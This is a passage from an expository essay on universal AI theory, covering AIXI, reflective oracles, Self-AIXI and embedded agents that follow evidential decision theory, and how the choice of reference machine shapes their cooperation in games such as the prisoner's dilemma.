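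AIXI has the same problem with other copies of AIXI. A program can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's mixture from below, but not AIXI's choices. A world with a second AIXI is therefore outside the class, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Adding AIXI to the class changes the mixture, which changes the best policy, and the new policy may be outside the enlarged class. A prior over worlds that contain the decider has this problem even if nobody else is in them, because every such world contains an agent as complex as the decider. Joint AIXI, which Cole Wyeth and Hutter described in 2025, uses a single Solomonoff mixture to predict both its own acts and its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues report that Joint AIXI's behaviour also falls outside its hypothesis class.

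### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid the regress with a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when T queries the same oracle.

The oracle can answer consistently even about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle says. Such a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes for certain, which would make 1 − r zero. If 1 − r were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no for certain, which would make 1 − r one. The only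 consistent value is r = 1/2, which the definition allows because an oracle may answer at random when p equals the program's actual probability of outputting 1.

The same device lets an agent compare the values of its acts by asking about programs that contain it. Leike and colleagues use the class of all worlds that programs with access to the oracle can produce. The best policy for a prior over that class is also a program with access to the oracle, so the class includes worlds that contain the agent. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even among other Bayesian agents of equal power.

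No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print a series of answers that approach the oracle's. However, nobody can tell from the series when an answer is close enough to act on.

Reflective oracles also leave some answers arbitrary. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Always answering yes would be correct, and so would always answering no. A reflective oracle selects one of these fixed points, and as in the five-and-ten problem, it may not be the better one.

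Having a grain of truth doesn't ensure that an agent learns to act well, either. Leike and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent may forever avoid an act it suspects of causing permanent harm, and so never learn whether it was right. They get better results from Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one world at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then draws again. If all the agents in a game do this, they converge to playing approximate Nash equilibria, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma still means defecting. Although these agents can predict others as capable as themselves, they still treat their own acts as inputs.

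Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, repair a gap in this work. Because the 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling, it had not correctly stated and proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which was about players who simply maximise expected utility. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such players also end up close to a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, players who care little about later rounds learn to choose each side about half the time. Bayesian decision theory doesn't require players to randomise, but they can do so here because the oracle has enough freedom in assigning outputs to programs that never finish to make the two sides exactly equal in value.

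All the players have to consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify. They find it more sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings, which is the case that matters most for EDT.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies that it might be following. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), it weights each policy by how accurately that policy has predicted the agent's actions. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as the policy mixture predicts. It doesn't have to plan its whole future, because the policy mixture gradually learns that the agent keeps choosing in this way.

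Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, assuming that its own policy is in the class of policies it considers. They did not construct a class that meets this assumption. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with reflective oracles, but leave open a second, more technical assumption about how the agent would behave in situations it doesn't reach. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests dropping such assumptions and having the agent sometimes act at random. The agent then only gets within some margin of the best policy, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random.

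Self-AIXI treats its actions as evidence about its own policy but not about its environment. Suppose it gives equal weight to two policies, one of which smokes on 90% of days and the other on 10%. If it smokes today, its probability of smoking tomorrow should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and if it abstains, 18%. Wyeth and colleagues note that one equation in the 2023 paper omits this update. Without it, the probability would be 50% either way, and the agent would be what they call "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". They think the omission was a mistake. But even with the update, the agent learns nothing about the lesion from smoking, because it treats its policy and its environment as independent. Meulemans and colleagues therefore count it among the agents that stand outside their environments.

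### Embedded universal agents

Meulemans and colleagues propose agents with a single prior over "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's acts as well as its percepts. After each act, and again after each percept, the agent multiplies each universe's weight by the probability that universe assigned to that act or percept. It chooses acts using the probability of each percept conditional on the history and the act. This is the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, so these agents follow EDT. Meulemans and colleagues chose the rule because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Both reasons support the rule's usefulness, but a causalist wouldn't accept either as showing that it is rational.

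Every act must have a positive probability after every history, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that including one completely random universe in the class is enough. The random universe keeps the formula defined but doesn't make the values sensible. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem considers only two universes. In the first, it always takes the $5 and the bills are worth their face value. In the second, its acts are random and it gets $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability. Taking the $10 would prove that it is in the second universe, where it expects to get $4 on average. If it gives the first universe most of the weight, it takes the $5. A universal prior would probably avoid this mistake, since it also contains short programs in which the agent takes the $10 and gets $10.

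In their main theorem about prediction, Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior has a grain of truth about the actual universe, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own acts converge to the true probabilities. To meet that condition, they adapt reflective oracles. They also construct an alternative, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult, and prove that it exists. When several such agents interact, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. This concept develops Spohn's dependency equilibria. Further conditions are needed to ensure that the agents' beliefs about correlation are correct.

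The most interesting result for EDT is a proof by Meulemans and colleagues that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The correlations arise because the prior gives shorter programs more weight. A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe one and reuse the description for the other, so it is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated agents. The agent therefore doesn't have to be told that others may resemble it.

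### What the reference machine decides

The theorem doesn't say how strong the correlation is. Take a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose each universe contains two players, who always cooperate or always defect, and both kinds of player are equally easy to describe. Describing the second player from scratch takes 4 bits. The remaining question is how many bits the reference machine needs for "the second player is a copy of the first":

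| Bits for "copy" | Chance that the other player matches | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 67% | 2.00 | 2.33 |

An increase from 3 bits to 4 changes EDT's recommendation from cooperating to defecting. Any universal computer can serve as the reference machine, and the theory has no rule for choosing one.

The choice of universal machine can permanently affect how AIXI acts. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI follow any given computable policy, as long as the reward it expects from that policy doesn't get too close to zero. Such a machine gives a large weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy ends all future reward, so AIXI never departs from it and never learns whether it is in such a world. The usual argument that the choice doesn't matter in the long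 run holds for predicting a sequence that one only observes. Changing the machine multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a factor within fixed limits, and enough data will outweigh it.

Correlations between an agent and its equals have the same weakness. Suppose an embedded agent and another player have both cooperated for 1,000 rounds, and the agent is considering its first defection. In one possible universe the other player is a copy and defects in the same round, while in another it is separate and keeps cooperating. Both universes gave the first 1,000 rounds a probability of 1, so the record has not changed their relative weights. The convergence theorem does not help, because it covers only the acts that the agent keeps taking. Testing the matter by defecting at random in a few rounds could mislead the agent, because a copy that drew its own random numbers would usually cooperate in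 those rounds, making defection look safe.
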